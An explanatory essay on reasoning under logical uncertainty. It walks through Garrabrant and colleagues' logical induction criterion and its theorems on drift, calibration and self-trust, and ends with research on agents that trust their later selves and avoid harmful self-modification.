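If she counts the failure correctly, her expected later credence is 0.5 in every row. By choosing what to look for, she can make good news more likely than bad, but she can't raise her credence on average. If she ignores the failure, spending nine hours looking for a proof and one looking for a counterexample will raise her credence by 0.10 on average, and she can calculate this before she begins.

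A search that finds support for a conjecture can even count against it. *Filtered data for a belief can rationally push you away from that belief* argues that a weak argument can lower a rational person's credence in its conclusion if she knows that somebody selected it. If the mathematician spends nine hours looking for support and finds only one weak lemma, she should probably be less confident than when she started.

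She should still make this correction despite the impossibility result. That result applies to someone who tries to model every way of choosing theorems, down to the last sentence, whereas she needs only to remember how she divided her ten hours. She is in a better position than the troll's victim because she chose the search herself. But she can't foresee every effect of the order in which a long search produces its results.

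Demski later questioned whether a reasoner should respond to proofs by conditioning at all. *Questioning GLS-Coherence* (June 2016) distinguishes two ways the reasoner might endorse its later credences. They might match its present credences conditional on whatever proofs it will have seen, or it might defer to them, as in van Fraassen's reflection principle. The two coincide if the reasoner knows exactly how it will respond to each proof, but a bounded reasoner often doesn't.

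Suppose a reasoner's credence in x, conditional on seeing a certain proof, is 0.3. She expects to think hard about the proof once she sees it, and considers herself equally likely to end up at 0.2 or 0.4. Neither is 0.3, so she will not be conditioning on the proof. She can still defer to whichever credence she reaches, and because the two average 0.3, she expects no change on average from her conditional credence. Demski concluded that deference was enough, which leaves a reasoner free to respond to proofs by a better rule than conditioning, as logical inductors do.

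## Logical induction: beliefs that no efficient trader can exploit

Suppose the trolled mathematician will buy or sell tickets that pay $1 if the twin prime conjecture is true, at a price in dollars equal to her credence. The troll lowers her credence to 0.001 and buys a ticket for a tenth of a cent. Then he raises it to 0.999 and sells the ticket back for 99.9 cents. He can repeat this until somebody settles the conjecture, and he never has more than a tenth of a cent at risk.

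Garrabrant and colleagues use this kind of loss to test reasoning about mathematics. A reasoner passes, and is called a logical inductor, if no efficient betting strategy can win an unlimited amount from it while risking only a limited amount. Their paper lists seventeen properties one might want in a reasoner under logical uncertainty. They designed their algorithm to have only two, being computable and being hard to exploit, and proved that ten others follow.

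### A market in mathematical claims

On each day, or time step, a deductive process adds finitely many sentences to a list of theorems. In the paper's main example, the list for day n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters, so the process is slow but eventually lists every theorem.

Each day the reasoner writes down a belief state, a finite list of sentences with a credence for each. Every sentence not on the list gets 0. The credences are also prices. If the reasoner gives a sentence 0.60, anyone may buy $1 tickets on it from the reasoner, or sell them to the reasoner, for 60 cents each.

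A trader is a program that produces a trading strategy for each day. It is efficient if the time it takes to produce the strategy for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The strategy is a formula that takes the prices up to and including that day's and returns the number of tickets to buy or sell. For example, a trader might compare the prices of a sentence φ and "not not φ", then buy the cheaper one and sell the more expensive one in proportion to the gap. If the prices are 50 and 58 cents, it buys 0.08 of a ticket on φ and sells 0.08 of a ticket on "not not φ". The payouts cancel whether φ is true or false, so the trader keeps the price difference of about two-thirds of a cent.

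The formula must be continuous, so that a tiny change in price makes only a tiny change in the order. Otherwise, there might be no workable prices. For example, a sentence might state that its own price today is below 50 cents. A trader would want to buy it at 49 cents, when it is true, and sell it at 50 cents, when it is false. If the trader switched abruptly from buying to selling, the reasoner could not set a price at which trading stops. If the order changes gradually, it must pass through zero at some price in between.

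Many of a trader's tickets will be on sentences that nobody has yet proved or refuted. To value them, Garrabrant and colleagues consider every way of assigning "true" or "false" to all sentences that is consistent with the theorems proved so far, judging consistency only by the logic of "and", "or" and "not". The trader has a net worth under each assignment. A trader exploits the reasoner if its net worth, across all days and all assignments still possible on each day, never falls below some fixed amount but has no upper limit.

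Suppose the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and the deductive process proves it on day 10. A trader that buys one ticket a day has spent $4.50 by day 9, when its tickets might still be worthless. From day 10 every ticket is worth $1, so each new purchase earns the trader 50 cents. The trader exploits the reasoner because its total profit grows without limit, while it never risked more than $4.50.

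A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody ever settles. Suppose it buys ten tickets on φ at 20 cents and ten on ψ at 30 cents, for $5 in all, and the process later proves "φ or ψ". In every assignment that remains possible, at least ten of the tickets pay $1 each, so the trader is at least $5 ahead even if neither φ nor ψ has a proof.

A sequence of belief states satisfies the logical induction criterion, relative to a given deductive process, if no efficient trader exploits it. This is much more lenient than de Finetti's condition, which rules out even a single sure loss. The criterion allows a trader that has computed a distant digit of pi to win 90 cents from a logical inductor, even many times over, as long as its total winnings stay finite.

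### Prices that meet the criterion

The paper's algorithm lets the reasoner see the traders' formulas before it sets the day's prices. Suppose there is one sentence and two traders. At price p, one orders 3 × (0.9 − p) tickets and the other orders 0.3 − p, where a negative order is a sale. Together they order 3 − 4p, which is zero at a price of 0.75. At that price the first buys 0.45 of a ticket and the second sells 0.45, so the reasoner has no net position and can't lose. The price is closer to 0.9 than to 0.3 because the first trader bets three times as much for the same price gap.

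With many sentences, the price of each may affect the orders for all the others, so the reasoner has to find all the prices at once. The proof that suitable prices exist uses a rule that takes a list of prices, adds to each the net number of tickets the traders would order at those prices, and then raises any result below 0 to 0 and lowers any above 1 to 1. Because the orders are continuous, there is a list of prices that this rule leaves unchanged, by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. At those prices, the traders' combined order for each sentence is zero, a purchase at $1, or a sale at $0, and none of these can make a profit. The reasoner searches for fractions close enough to these prices that the combined order for day n gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars, whichever sentences are true, which keeps the total gain below $1 however many days pass.

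This defeats one combined trader, but there are infinitely many efficient traders, and if the algorithm simply added up their orders, one trader's growing losses could offset another's growing profits. The algorithm therefore makes a version of each trader for every whole-dollar budget b. The version with budget b scales down any order that could take its net worth below −b in an assignment that is still possible.

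The algorithm then combines these versions into a "trading firm". It lists the efficient traders by pairing every program with every polynomial time limit, and it ignores a program's order if the program runs over its limit. Trader number k joins on day k, and the firm multiplies the orders of its version with budget b by 2^(−k−b). Each version can be at most $b down before this scaling, and the sum of b × 2^(−k−b) over all k and b is 2, so the firm can never be more than $2 down.

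The proof that this works is short:

1. Suppose some efficient trader, number k on the list, exploits the reasoner. Then one of its budgeted versions also does, say the one with budget b.
2. The firm's net worth is always at least 2^(−k−b) times that version's net worth, minus $2, so it must grow without limit too.
3. But the reasoner sets its prices so that the firm never gains as much as $1 in total.

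This is a contradiction, so no efficient trader exploits the reasoner.

### Buying early and selling late

A trader can make money from drift that it can foresee, even though the criterion doesn't mention drift. Suppose a program can quickly write out an endless sequence of sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, …, each of which may be very hard to prove. The reasoner gives φₙ a credence of 0.60 on day n and always raises it to 0.80 by day 2n. Its price for each sentence therefore makes the same change that the person who said 60% expected.

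A trader that knows the pattern buys a ticket on φ₁₀ on day 10, sells it back on day 20, and uses the money towards a ticket on φ₂₀.

| Day | Sells at 80 cents | Buys at 60 cents | Cash afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | nothing | φ₁₀ | −$0.60 |
| 20 | φ₁₀ | φ₂₀ | −$0.40 |
| 40 | φ₂₀ | φ₄₀ | −$0.20 |
| 80 | φ₄₀ | φ₈₀ | $0.00 |
| 160 | φ₈₀ | φ₁₆₀ | $0.20 |

The trader's one unsold ticket might be worthless, so the last column is also the trader's lowest possible net worth. This minimum never falls below −60 cents, and it rises by 20 cents a round while the pattern lasts. Once the trader has sold a ticket back, its profit on that ticket no longer depends on whether the sentence is true. If the pattern lasted forever, the trader would exploit the reasoner, so a logical inductor's prices cannot follow this pattern forever.

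The trader has to limit how many tickets it holds. Without a limit, it might buy φₙ on every day n and sell it on day 2n. It would still make 20 cents on every ticket it sold, but by day 1,000 it would have spent $600 on a thousand tickets and taken in $400 from selling the first 500. If the other 500 turned out worthless, it would be $200 down. By day 2,000 it could be $400 down. Its possible losses grow without limit, so it doesn't exploit the reasoner under the definition. Garrabrant and colleagues' general solution is for a trader to track which of its investments are already sure to pay, and scale down new ones so that the rest never put more than $1 at risk.

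The trader also doesn't need to predict when the price will rise, because it can wait until the price reaches 80 cents. To keep its strategy continuous, it would start selling slightly below that price and sell more as the price climbed.

The same strategy works on a single sentence whose price keeps swinging. If the price falls below 0.4 infinitely often and rises above 0.6 infinitely often, a trader that holds at most one ticket can buy below 0.4, sell above 0.6 and make at least 20 cents on each swing. So a logical inductor's credence in any one sentence must converge, unlike the trolled mathematician's. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that the limiting credences obey the laws of probability. They are 1 for every theorem, 0 for every refutable sentence, and strictly between 0 and 1 for the rest.

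### Preemptive Learning

The general result about foreseeable rises and falls is a theorem that the paper calls Preemptive Learning. Let Pₙ(φₙ) be the reasoner's credence in φₙ on day n. Let topₙ be the highest credence it gives φₙ on day n or any later day, and lowₙ the lowest. (Strictly, these are the least upper bound and the greatest lower bound.) If an efficient program can write out the sequence, then

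liminf Pₙ(φₙ) = liminf topₙ

limsup Pₙ(φₙ) = limsup lowₙ

The liminf and limsup of a sequence are the lower and upper ends of the narrowest range such that, for any positive margin, the sequence eventually stays within that margin of the range.

In the example, topₙ is at least 0.80 for every n. The first equation therefore implies that the credence on day n can be below 0.79 only finitely many times, so the reasoner must eventually stop starting at 0.60. The second equation implies that if the reasoner always ends up lowering its credence in φₙ to 0.30 or less, then after some point it will start no higher than about 0.30.

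A logical inductor can therefore become confident in statements before they are proved. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no proof covers all inputs at once and each run takes far longer than the last. Let φₙ state that the output on input n is 0, 1 or 2. Running the program on input n would prove φₙ, so the credence in each φₙ eventually approaches 1. Preemptive Learning then implies that the credence in φₙ is close to 1 on day n for all large n, perhaps long before the run finishes. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the reasoner to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who checked enough of Ramanujan's unproved claims to begin trusting the others.

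The theorem does not require this when only some of the claims are true. Suppose φₙ is the claim that a certain very remote digit of pi, determined by n, is a 7. The credence in the true sentences will rise to 1, but about nine sentences in ten are false, and their credence may never exceed 0.10. The liminf of topₙ is then about 0.10, so a starting credence of 0.10 satisfies the theorem. Another theorem in the paper shows that the reasoner settles on 0.10, provided that no efficient strategy can select a group of these digits in which 7s are more or less common than one in ten.

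The stronger, affine form of Preemptive Learning covers combinations of sentences, such as buying a ticket on φₙ while selling one on ψₙ. The combinations must stay below some fixed size, but the number of tickets in them can depend on the prices. Suppose the reasoner starts at 0.50 on both φₙ and ψₙ, then moves either to 0.80 and 0.60 or to 0.40 and 0.20, and nobody can tell in advance which it will be. The simple form of the theorem may not rule this out, because neither credence consistently rises or falls. But the gap between them always grows from 0 to 0.20, so a trader can buy φₙ, sell ψₙ, and later undo both trades for a profit of 20 cents in either case. The affine form implies that this pattern can't continue.

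### Recurring Unbiasedness

Preemptive Learning applies to changes that happen every time, whereas the norm against predictable drift also covers changes that happen only on average. Suppose the reasoner starts with a credence of 0.60 in each sentence. By day 2n, its credence has risen to 0.95 for two-thirds of the sentences and fallen to 0.50 for the rest, so the average has risen to 0.80. Many of the credences that fell to 0.50 go on falling to 0, so infinitely many sentences never have a credence above 0.60. The first equation of Preemptive Learning therefore permits the starting credences.

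Recurring Unbiasedness compares credences with the truth instead. It requires an efficiently computable sequence of sentences, each of which the axioms either prove or refute. Let tᵢ be 1 if φᵢ is a theorem and 0 if not. Choose a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 for each sentence, so that the weights add up to infinity. The weights may depend on the prices up to day i, by the same kind of efficient and continuous rule that traders use. After n sentences, the average error is

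[w₁(P₁(φ₁) − t₁) + … + wₙ(Pₙ(φₙ) − tₙ)] / (w₁ + … + wₙ)

By the theorem, this average comes arbitrarily close to 0 infinitely often, and if it converges, it converges to 0.

With all the weights equal to 1, the theorem rules out a reasoner that forever assigns conjectures a probability of 0.5 when a steady 30% of them are true. One can also apply it to each subject separately, for example by giving number theory a weight of 1 and geometry a weight of 0. Weights that pick out the sentences priced near 0.80 give a result about calibration. A reasoner can fake calibration by quoting 80% for a few certainties to offset a poor record on its other 80% claims, but someone who can separate the certainties from the rest will find a bias in each group. Recurring Unbiasedness covers every group that an efficient rule can pick out.

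Applying it twice also shows that the average rise from 0.60 to 0.80 can't continue forever. It implies that the share of true sentences is 0.60 when applied to the credences on day n. If one relabels the sequence so that φₙ is the sentence for day 2n, it also applies to the later credences and implies that the share is 0.80, which contradicts the first result. More generally, if the average early credence, the average later credence and the share of true sentences all converge, they must converge to the same number.

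The reasoner's average error may not converge. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a sequence of sentences in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. Each block has its own remote digit of pi, and all its sentences are true if that digit is even and false if it is odd. A reasoner that can't predict the digits should assign every sentence a probability of 0.5. But each block makes up about 90% of all the sentences so far, so at least 90% of them are true at the end of a true block, and at most about 10% are at the end of a false one. The reasoner will look badly biased most of the time, though its average error keeps passing through 0 as the share of true sentences swings back and forth. This is why the theorem guarantees only that the bias repeatedly returns to about 0.

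A further theorem gives a stronger guarantee when the reasoner gets feedback. If the weights pick out sentences far enough apart that an efficient program can find each answer before the next sentence comes up, the average error converges to 0.

Preemptive Learning and Recurring Unbiasedness both concern the reasoner's actual record. In terms of the mathematician with 1,000 conjectures, they rule out drift in the frequencies, so they support the part of the norm that covers many claims. Separate theorems cover what a logical inductor expects to believe later.

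### Any finite number of mistakes

The criterion does not constrain a reasoner's beliefs on any single day. By a theorem called Closure under Finite Perturbations, if two sequences of belief states differ on only finitely many days, then both are logical inductors or neither is. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of taking a logical inductor and setting its credence in every sentence to 0 on day 23. On that day it is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 is false, and a trader could make a million dollars by taking a million free tickets on proved theorems. The reasoner is still a logical inductor, because exploitation requires unlimited winnings and a million dollars is finite.

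A reasoner could still be a logical inductor if its beliefs were nonsense for the first billion days, so no finite record of its beliefs, however bad, can show that it is not one. The person who says 60% today and expects to say 80% in an hour would lose 20 cents to a trader, but doing this once, or even a thousand times, would not violate the criterion. The criterion therefore does not directly support the part of the norm that covers single claims.

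For the algorithm in the paper, the inequalities in the proof limit how long a pattern of drift can last. They imply that the version of trader k with budget b can never win more than 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars after it joins. But k is a position on a list of all programs paired with all polynomials, so it will usually be enormous. Even for trader number 1,000 with a budget of $1, the limit is about 6 × 10³⁰¹ dollars. At 20 cents a round, this would allow the reasoner to drift from 0.60 to 0.80 about 3 × 10³⁰² times. The limit also doesn't set a date by which the drift must end, since the rounds can be very far apart. The trader in the table, which doubles its waiting time with every round, would need until about day 10 billion to make $6.

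Some of the slowness is unavoidable for any logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no program can take a theorem and a margin and return a day after which the credence in the theorem will always be within that margin of 1. Such a program could be used to decide whether any given sentence φ is a theorem, by running two searches side by side. The first looks for a proof of φ. The second looks for a margin and a day, later than the day the program returns for that margin, on which the credence in φ differs from 1 by more than the margin. If φ is a theorem, the first search succeeds. If it isn't, the credence settles somewhere below 1, so the second search succeeds with a small enough margin. Logicians have proved that no program can decide this for every sentence, so the program that returns these days can't exist.

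This result rules out a deadline that works for every theorem. It doesn't show that learning must be slow for any particular family of easy questions. The paper also leaves open how a logical inductor's running time trades off against its speed of convergence.

### Which patterns count

The theorems cover only patterns that an efficient trader can find, so they allow a credence of 0.5 in the next bit from a cryptographically secure generator. This roughly fits the norm against predictable drift, which covers only drift that a reasoner could have foreseen with the resources it had.

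However, the known algorithm takes far longer each day than any of the traders it has to guard against, so the reasoner could have enough computing power to detect a drift that no efficient trader can exploit. In another respect, the criterion is stricter than real life requires, because it counts a trader as efficient even if its running time grows as the hundredth power of n.

Polynomial time is a convenient choice for the proofs, and the framework doesn't depend on it. If the only traders admitted were those whose running time grows in proportion to n, the same construction would give a reasoner that needs less time but misses more patterns. Each class of traders gives a different standard of foreseeable drift, and the theory doesn't determine which class is right for a given reasoner.

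### From existence proof to practical reasoner

The algorithm shows that a computable reasoner can meet the criterion, but nobody could run it for long. It finds each day's prices by trying possible belief states one at a time until one works. To test each one, it checks the traders' profits under every assignment of true and false to the sentences they trade, and 100 sentences have about 10³⁰ assignments. The algorithm also can't set other questions aside to work on one that someone wants answered, such as Goldbach's conjecture.

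Garrabrant and colleagues did not intend their algorithm for practical use. They compare it to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction from the 1960s, which no computer can carry out in full. That theory combines the forecasts of all possible programs and gives more weight to the simpler and more successful ones, an idea now common in practical statistics and machine learning. They suggest, without trying it themselves, that someone might similarly take a limited subject, a modest collection of fast traders and an approximate method of finding prices, and see whether the result learns to respect logical patterns.

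*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* identified two gaps in the theory four years later. The theory set no upper limit on what a bounded reasoner can do, and it gave no usable estimate of how much computation such a reasoner would need for a given task. Without that estimate, a person with an hour to think cannot use the theory to work out how much drift she should have removed from her beliefs by the end.

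*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, which Demski wrote with Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer, concerns decisions rather than beliefs. Its agent faces a series of choices and considers hypotheses that each recommend an option and predict a reward for taking it. Roughly, a rational agent must test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follow the ones that deliver the rewards they predict. Like a logical inductor, such an agent need not be logically omniscient. The theory also applies to games in which other players predict what the agent will do, where assuming omniscience can lead to contradictions. The paper also proves a result about which strategies several such agents can settle on when they play each other.

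This partly answers Savage's complaint about bets on the digits of pi. But the requirement to test each hypothesis infinitely often again constrains only the long run. An agent could delay the first test, and so ignore good advice, for any finite time and still satisfy the requirement.

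## Self-trust: what a logical inductor expects to believe later

Preemptive Learning and Recurring Unbiasedness limit how a logical inductor's credences actually change. The norm for a single claim instead relates a reasoner's credence today to the credence it expects to have later, so the reasoner needs beliefs about its own future credences.

A logical inductor needs no special machinery to have opinions about its own later credences. A computable procedure produces those credences, so "the credence in φ on day 1,000 is above 0.7" is a claim of arithmetic, and the reasoner can assign it a credence like any other claim. Garrabrant and colleagues prove four theorems about the credences a logical inductor assigns to such claims.

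### Later credences as quantities

The theorems use a deferral function f, which maps each day n to the later day whose beliefs are in question. f(n) must be greater than n, and a program must be able to compute it in time no greater than some fixed power of f(n). The later day can be day n + 1, day 2n, or even day 2^(2ⁿ). The second condition excludes a function that equals n + 1 or n + 2 depending on the result of an enormous calculation, because a trader waiting for that day could not tell when it had arrived.

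A logically uncertain variable is a formula that, according to the axioms, has exactly one value. One example equals 1 if the twin prime conjecture is true and 0 if it is false. Another is the reasoner's own credence in φ on day f(n). The theorems cover variables with values between 0 and 1.

On day n, the reasoner's expectation of such a variable X is the average of its credences in the n claims "X > 0", "X > 1/n", "X > 2/n" and so on up to "X > (n − 1)/n". Suppose it thinks X is equally likely to be 0.95 or 0.65. On day 10, it is certain of the first seven claims and gives 0.5 to the other three, so its expectation is 8.5/10, or 0.85. On day 100, the finer grid gives the correct average, 0.80. Garrabrant and colleagues use thresholds because a reasoner that has not yet realised that X has only one value might give high credence to several values at once. Multiplying each value by its credence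 and adding the results could then give an expectation above 1, whereas an average of credences is always between 0 and 1.

### No Expected Net Update

Let m be the later day f(n), and write Eₙ for the reasoner's expectation on day n. The symbol ≈ means that the difference between the two sides approaches 0 as n grows, so these theorems also allow any finite number of mistakes. For any sequence of variables Xₙ that an efficient program can write out, the theorem called Expected Future Expectations is

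Eₙ(Xₙ) ≈ Eₙ(Eₘ(Xₙ))

The reasoner's expectation of Xₙ today is close to what it expects to expect on day m. If Xₙ is 1 when a sentence φₙ is true and 0 when it is false, this becomes the theorem called No Expected Net Update:

Pₙ(φₙ) ≈ Eₙ(Pₘ(φₙ))

This is the norm for a single claim, except that it holds only in the long run and only for claims in an efficiently computable sequence.

To see why it holds, suppose a logical inductor prices φₙ at 60 cents but expects the price to be 80 cents on day m. It will then sell a $1 ticket on φₙ for 60 cents and pay 80 cents for a bundle of tickets that pays out whatever the price of φₙ turns out to be on day m. A trader buys the ticket and sells the bundle. On day m the two have the same price, because the bundle's payout is by then a number that anyone can read off the market. The trader undoes both trades:

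| Price of φₙ on day m | Trader's gain on the ticket | Trader's gain on the bundle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 cents | 30 | −10 | 20 cents |
| 80 cents | 20 | 0 | 20 cents |
| 60 cents | 0 | 20 | 20 cents |
| 30 cents | −30 | 50 | 20 cents |

This trader makes 20 cents whatever the price does, because its profit comes from the gap between the reasoner's credence and the reasoner's own forecast. Van Fraassen's bookmaker relied on the same gap. The trader in the earlier example, by contrast, profited only because the price rose from 0.60 to 0.80.

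The proof of the first theorem follows the same route:

1. On any day, the reasoner's expectation of a variable is close to its expectation of that expectation. This result, Iterated Expectations, holds because a trader can calculate the inner expectation from the day's prices and would profit from any lasting gap.
2. Applied on day m to Xₙ, it gives Eₘ(Xₙ) ≈ Eₘ(Eₘ(Xₙ)). The second condition on f ensures that an efficient program can work out which variable belongs to which day.
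3. On day n, the reasoner may have to refer to day m by a program that computes f(n), because a number like 2^(2ⁿ) has too many digits to write out in time. By day m, it will have learned to treat the program and the written number as names for the same day.
4. Let Dₙ be the difference between Xₙ and the reasoner's day-m expectation of Xₙ. By steps 2 and 3, the expected value of Dₙ on day m is close to 0.
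5. Preemptive Learning also holds for expectations. The highest expected value of Dₙ from day n onwards is at least its value on day m, and the lowest is at most that value. The expected value on day n therefore can't stay below 0 or above 0 by any fixed margin, so it approaches 0.

The proof applies Preemptive Learning to the difference, so it doesn't require the reasoner to predict either Xₙ or its own later opinion of Xₙ.

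### An average that stays put

Like conservation of expected evidence, the theorem restricts only the average of the reasoner's possible later credences, so the reasoner can still expect its credence to change. For example, a reasoner that gives 0.10 to the claim that a certain remote digit of pi is a 7, and will have worked out the digit by day m, can be almost certain that its credence will move by at least 0.09.

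The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the forecast is accurate, since both sides of the equation are opinions the reasoner holds on day n. A reasoner could start each φₙ at 0.60, expect its later credence to be 0.60 on average, and always end at 0.80. This would satisfy No Expected Net Update but violate Preemptive Learning. Preemptive Learning alone, however, would allow a reasoner to keep forecasting drift in its credences that never happens. A logical inductor must eventually avoid both faults.

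*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), which restates these results, describes the theorem as showing that logical inductors don't expect their future beliefs to be wrong, on net, in any particular direction. A reasoner may still expect errors that cancel out. Persi's listener, for example, expected to become certain of either heads or tails, with equal probability, and thought she would be overconfident either way. Ruling this out requires the third theorem.

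### Supposing a later credence

Let wₘ be a weight between 0 and 1 that an efficient and continuous rule calculates from the prices up to day m. The theorem called No Expected Net Update under Conditionals is

Eₙ(Xₙ × wₘ) ≈ Eₙ(Eₘ(Xₙ) × wₘ)

In the listener's case, let X be 1 if the coin landed heads and 0 if it landed tails. The weight is 0 for later credences up to 0.8, rises steadily to 1 at 0.9, and is 1 above that. She sees a 0.5 chance that she will become certain of heads, and in that case a 0.95 chance that the coin did land heads. The left side is 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475, and the right side is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. A logical inductor can't sustain such a mismatch over an infinite series of similar cases, even though its expected credence would never drift.

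Dividing both sides by the expected weight gives an approximate form of van Fraassen's reflection principle. If the reasoner supposes that its later expectation of X will be in a certain range, then its current expectation of X approximately equals its current expectation of that later expectation. The division is safe only if the expected weight doesn't shrink towards 0, because dividing by a tiny number would magnify the remaining error.

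The fourth theorem, Self-Trust, is an inequality. Choose a threshold p and a small margin δ, and let I be a weight that depends on the reasoner's credence in φₙ on day m:

- I is 0 if that credence is p or less.
- I rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 as the credence goes from p to p + δ.
- I is 1 if the credence is above p + δ.

If we write T for the variable that is 1 when φₙ is true and 0 when it is false, the theorem is

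Eₙ(T × I) ≳ p × Eₙ(I)

where ≳ means that the left side may fall short of the right only by an amount that approaches 0. Roughly, on the supposition that its later credence in φₙ will exceed p, the reasoner gives φₙ at least p now. If it currently thinks a conjecture has a 10% chance of being true, it should still answer "at least 95%" when asked how likely the conjecture would be if it were going to become more than 95% sure.

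The inequality follows from the third theorem. Whenever I is above zero, the later credence exceeds p, so the later credence times I is at least p times I. The threshold and the margin may both change from day to day, provided suitable efficient rules generate them.

Self-Trust resembles Dorst's principle of Trust, which allowed a referee checking a proof to expect their confidence to rise from 0.50 to 0.75. A logical inductor can't keep expecting such rises, because it must also satisfy No Expected Net Update.

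### A sentence about its own later credence

The Self-Trust theorem would be false if it used a sharp cutoff at p instead of a gradual weight, and a reasoner that obeyed the sharp version would be making a mistake.

Logicians can express the sentence "my credence in this sentence on day m will be below 0.5" in arithmetic, by a standard method that Gödel used. If the reasoner supposes that its credence in the sentence on day m will be 0.5 or more, it should give the sentence a credence of 0, because the sentence is then false. But exact trust would require a credence of at least 0.5 on the same supposition.

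A logical inductor can assign a price to a sentence about that same price, such as "my credence in this sentence today is below 0.8", which is like the sentence that made continuous trading necessary. Traders would buy it at any price noticeably below 0.8 and sell it at any price noticeably above 0.8, so the price can't stay in either range. The Paradox Resistance theorem states that, with one such sentence for every day, the inductor's credence in each day's sentence on that day converges to 0.8 as the days go on. The same holds for any other threshold strictly between 0 and 1.

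Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to a friend with a precise brain scanner, who asks how likely you think it is that, at ten o'clock tomorrow, you will assign this very claim a probability below 80%. If you become confident that you will, your confidence should fall, and if you become confident that you won't, it should rise. A logical inductor's probability for such a sentence ends up so close to 80% that no efficient trader can predict which side of 80% it will be on. To such a trader, the probability looks 80% likely to be just below 80%, which would make the sentence true, and 20% likely to be just above.

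Now return to the sentence about day m, with its threshold of 0.5. For illustration, suppose the reasoner thinks that its later credence is equally likely to be 0.4999999, which would make the sentence true, or 0.5000001, which would make it false. Three choices of weight give different results:

| Weight on the later credence | Left side: Eₙ(T × I) | Right side: p × Eₙ(I) | Inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
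| Jumps from 0 to 1 at 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | Fails badly |
| Rises from 0 at 0.49 to 1 at 0.50 | about 0.5 | about 0.49 | Holds |
| Rises from 0 at 0.50 to 1 at 0.51 | 0 | 0.0000025 | Holds, apart from a tiny error |

The sharp cutoff selects exactly the cases where the sentence is false. A gradual weight starting at 0.49 is nearly the same for both possible credences, so it includes the true cases along with the false ones, and the sentence is true about half the time. A logical inductor will therefore assign the sentence a probability of about 0.5 given that its later credence is extremely close to 0.5, but almost 0 given that it is exactly 0.5. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* describes this as giving the reasoner only limited-precision access to its later beliefs.

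In this exception to the reflection principle, unlike the examples given by van Fraassen's critics, the later reasoner has lost no information and is thinking as well as ever. The earlier reasoner can still do better on this sentence, because supposing what the later credence will be settles whether the sentence is true.

### Trust on other suppositions

The weights in these theorems come from the reasoner's own prices. The theorems therefore cover the supposition that its later credence will be above 0.7, but not every other supposition it might make. For example, if the reasoner supposes that a remote digit of pi is even, its credence that the digit is even is 1. But if nobody will have computed the digit by day m, its expected credence on day m is still 0.5 under that supposition, because it won't know then that the digit is even.

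*Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)*, an essay on agents that choose their own successors, relies on this kind of trust. One step in its proof assumes that, supposing the agent takes a particular action, its expectation of how well things will go equals what it expects its later self to expect. The essay calls this assumption "emphatically false in general" but suggests that it may hold when the later self is certain to know whether the agent took that action.

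There is good reason to expect it to hold in that case. If the reasoner will have settled a claim by day m, its credence on that day will be close to 1 if the claim is true and close to 0 if it is false. Assuming that the claim is true is then almost the same as assuming that the later credence will be above 0.5, which the conditional theorem covers, provided the claim isn't too improbable to begin with.

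A reader objected that a logical inductor never becomes certain of a true sentence that its axioms can't prove. The essay's author replied by restricting the idea to claims that get settled by the day in question, such as which action the agent took, and later became less confident that the property holds for every supposition. Another problem is that the agent's credences conditional on taking an action it hardly ever takes can become nonsensical unless it sometimes tries that action as an experiment. But the proof assumes that the agent always picks the action that looks best, so it fails if the agent experiments.

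Self-Trust also applies only to the later credences that the reasoner's algorithm mathematically defines. If a cosmic ray flipped a bit in the memory of a computer running the algorithm, the computer might print something else, and the theorem gives no reason to trust that output. Similarly, someone about to take LSQ has no reason to defer to whatever her brain produces under the drug.

The theorems also don't give one logical inductor a reason to trust another, even if the other has thought for far longer. For a sentence that the axioms neither prove nor refute, one inductor might settle on a probability of 0.3 and the other on 0.6, and no proof will ever show that either was wrong. Demski has cited an unpublished theorem that two inductors come to trust each other on questions where they get enough feedback. According to *Abram Demski*, a page about his work from the research training programme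 MATS, his project there is to model human scientific and philosophical progress as one inductor and AI progress as another, and to study when one should trust the other.

### Agents that could rewrite themselves

An agent that distrusts its later choices has a reason to change how it will make them. Researchers say a property "tiles" if an agent with that property has no wish to remove it from its successors. *Seeking Collaborators*, a description of Demski's research on the problem, calls self-trust the bottleneck for avoiding harmful self-modification.

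*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) defines one agent as trusting another, which may be its own later self, if the first would not prefer to modify the second when given the chance. The definition is relative to a stated set of possible modifications. It concerns choices and leaves open whether the two agents have the same credences.

An agent that follows updateless decision theory judges each action by the credences it started with, and so does what it would have wanted to commit to in advance. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have handed over the $10 after heads. An agent that has seen heads gains nothing by paying, but an updateless agent pays anyway, because before the toss the policy of paying had an expected value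 of 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45.

Their first theorem covers an agent that chooses its whole policy at once, deciding in advance how to respond to every possible observation. It assumes that a policy's value depends only on the agent's outward behaviour. Any policy that involves self-modification then has an equally good counterpart with the same behaviour but no self-modification, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and his co-authors find this unsatisfying because the agent makes no later decisions that it would have to trust. They want a result that respects what they call the Vingean Principle, under which an agent must be able to trust a later self whose choices it can't predict in detail.

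An agent that chooses one action at a time comes closer, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must press a button twice, with its memory of the first press erased in between. It wins $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other choice to be red, it will press red, and it would do better if it could force both choices to be green. Their main theorem therefore needs stronger assumptions:

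- **Limited self-modification.** A self-modifying action fixes exactly one other choice, and the choice it fixes is not itself a self-modification.
- **Fairness.** Forcing a choice is worth as much as behaving in the same outward way, without the modification, and supposing that the agent would make that choice anyway.
- **Coordination.** The agent is certain that the action it will choose separately in another situation also belongs to the best joint plan.
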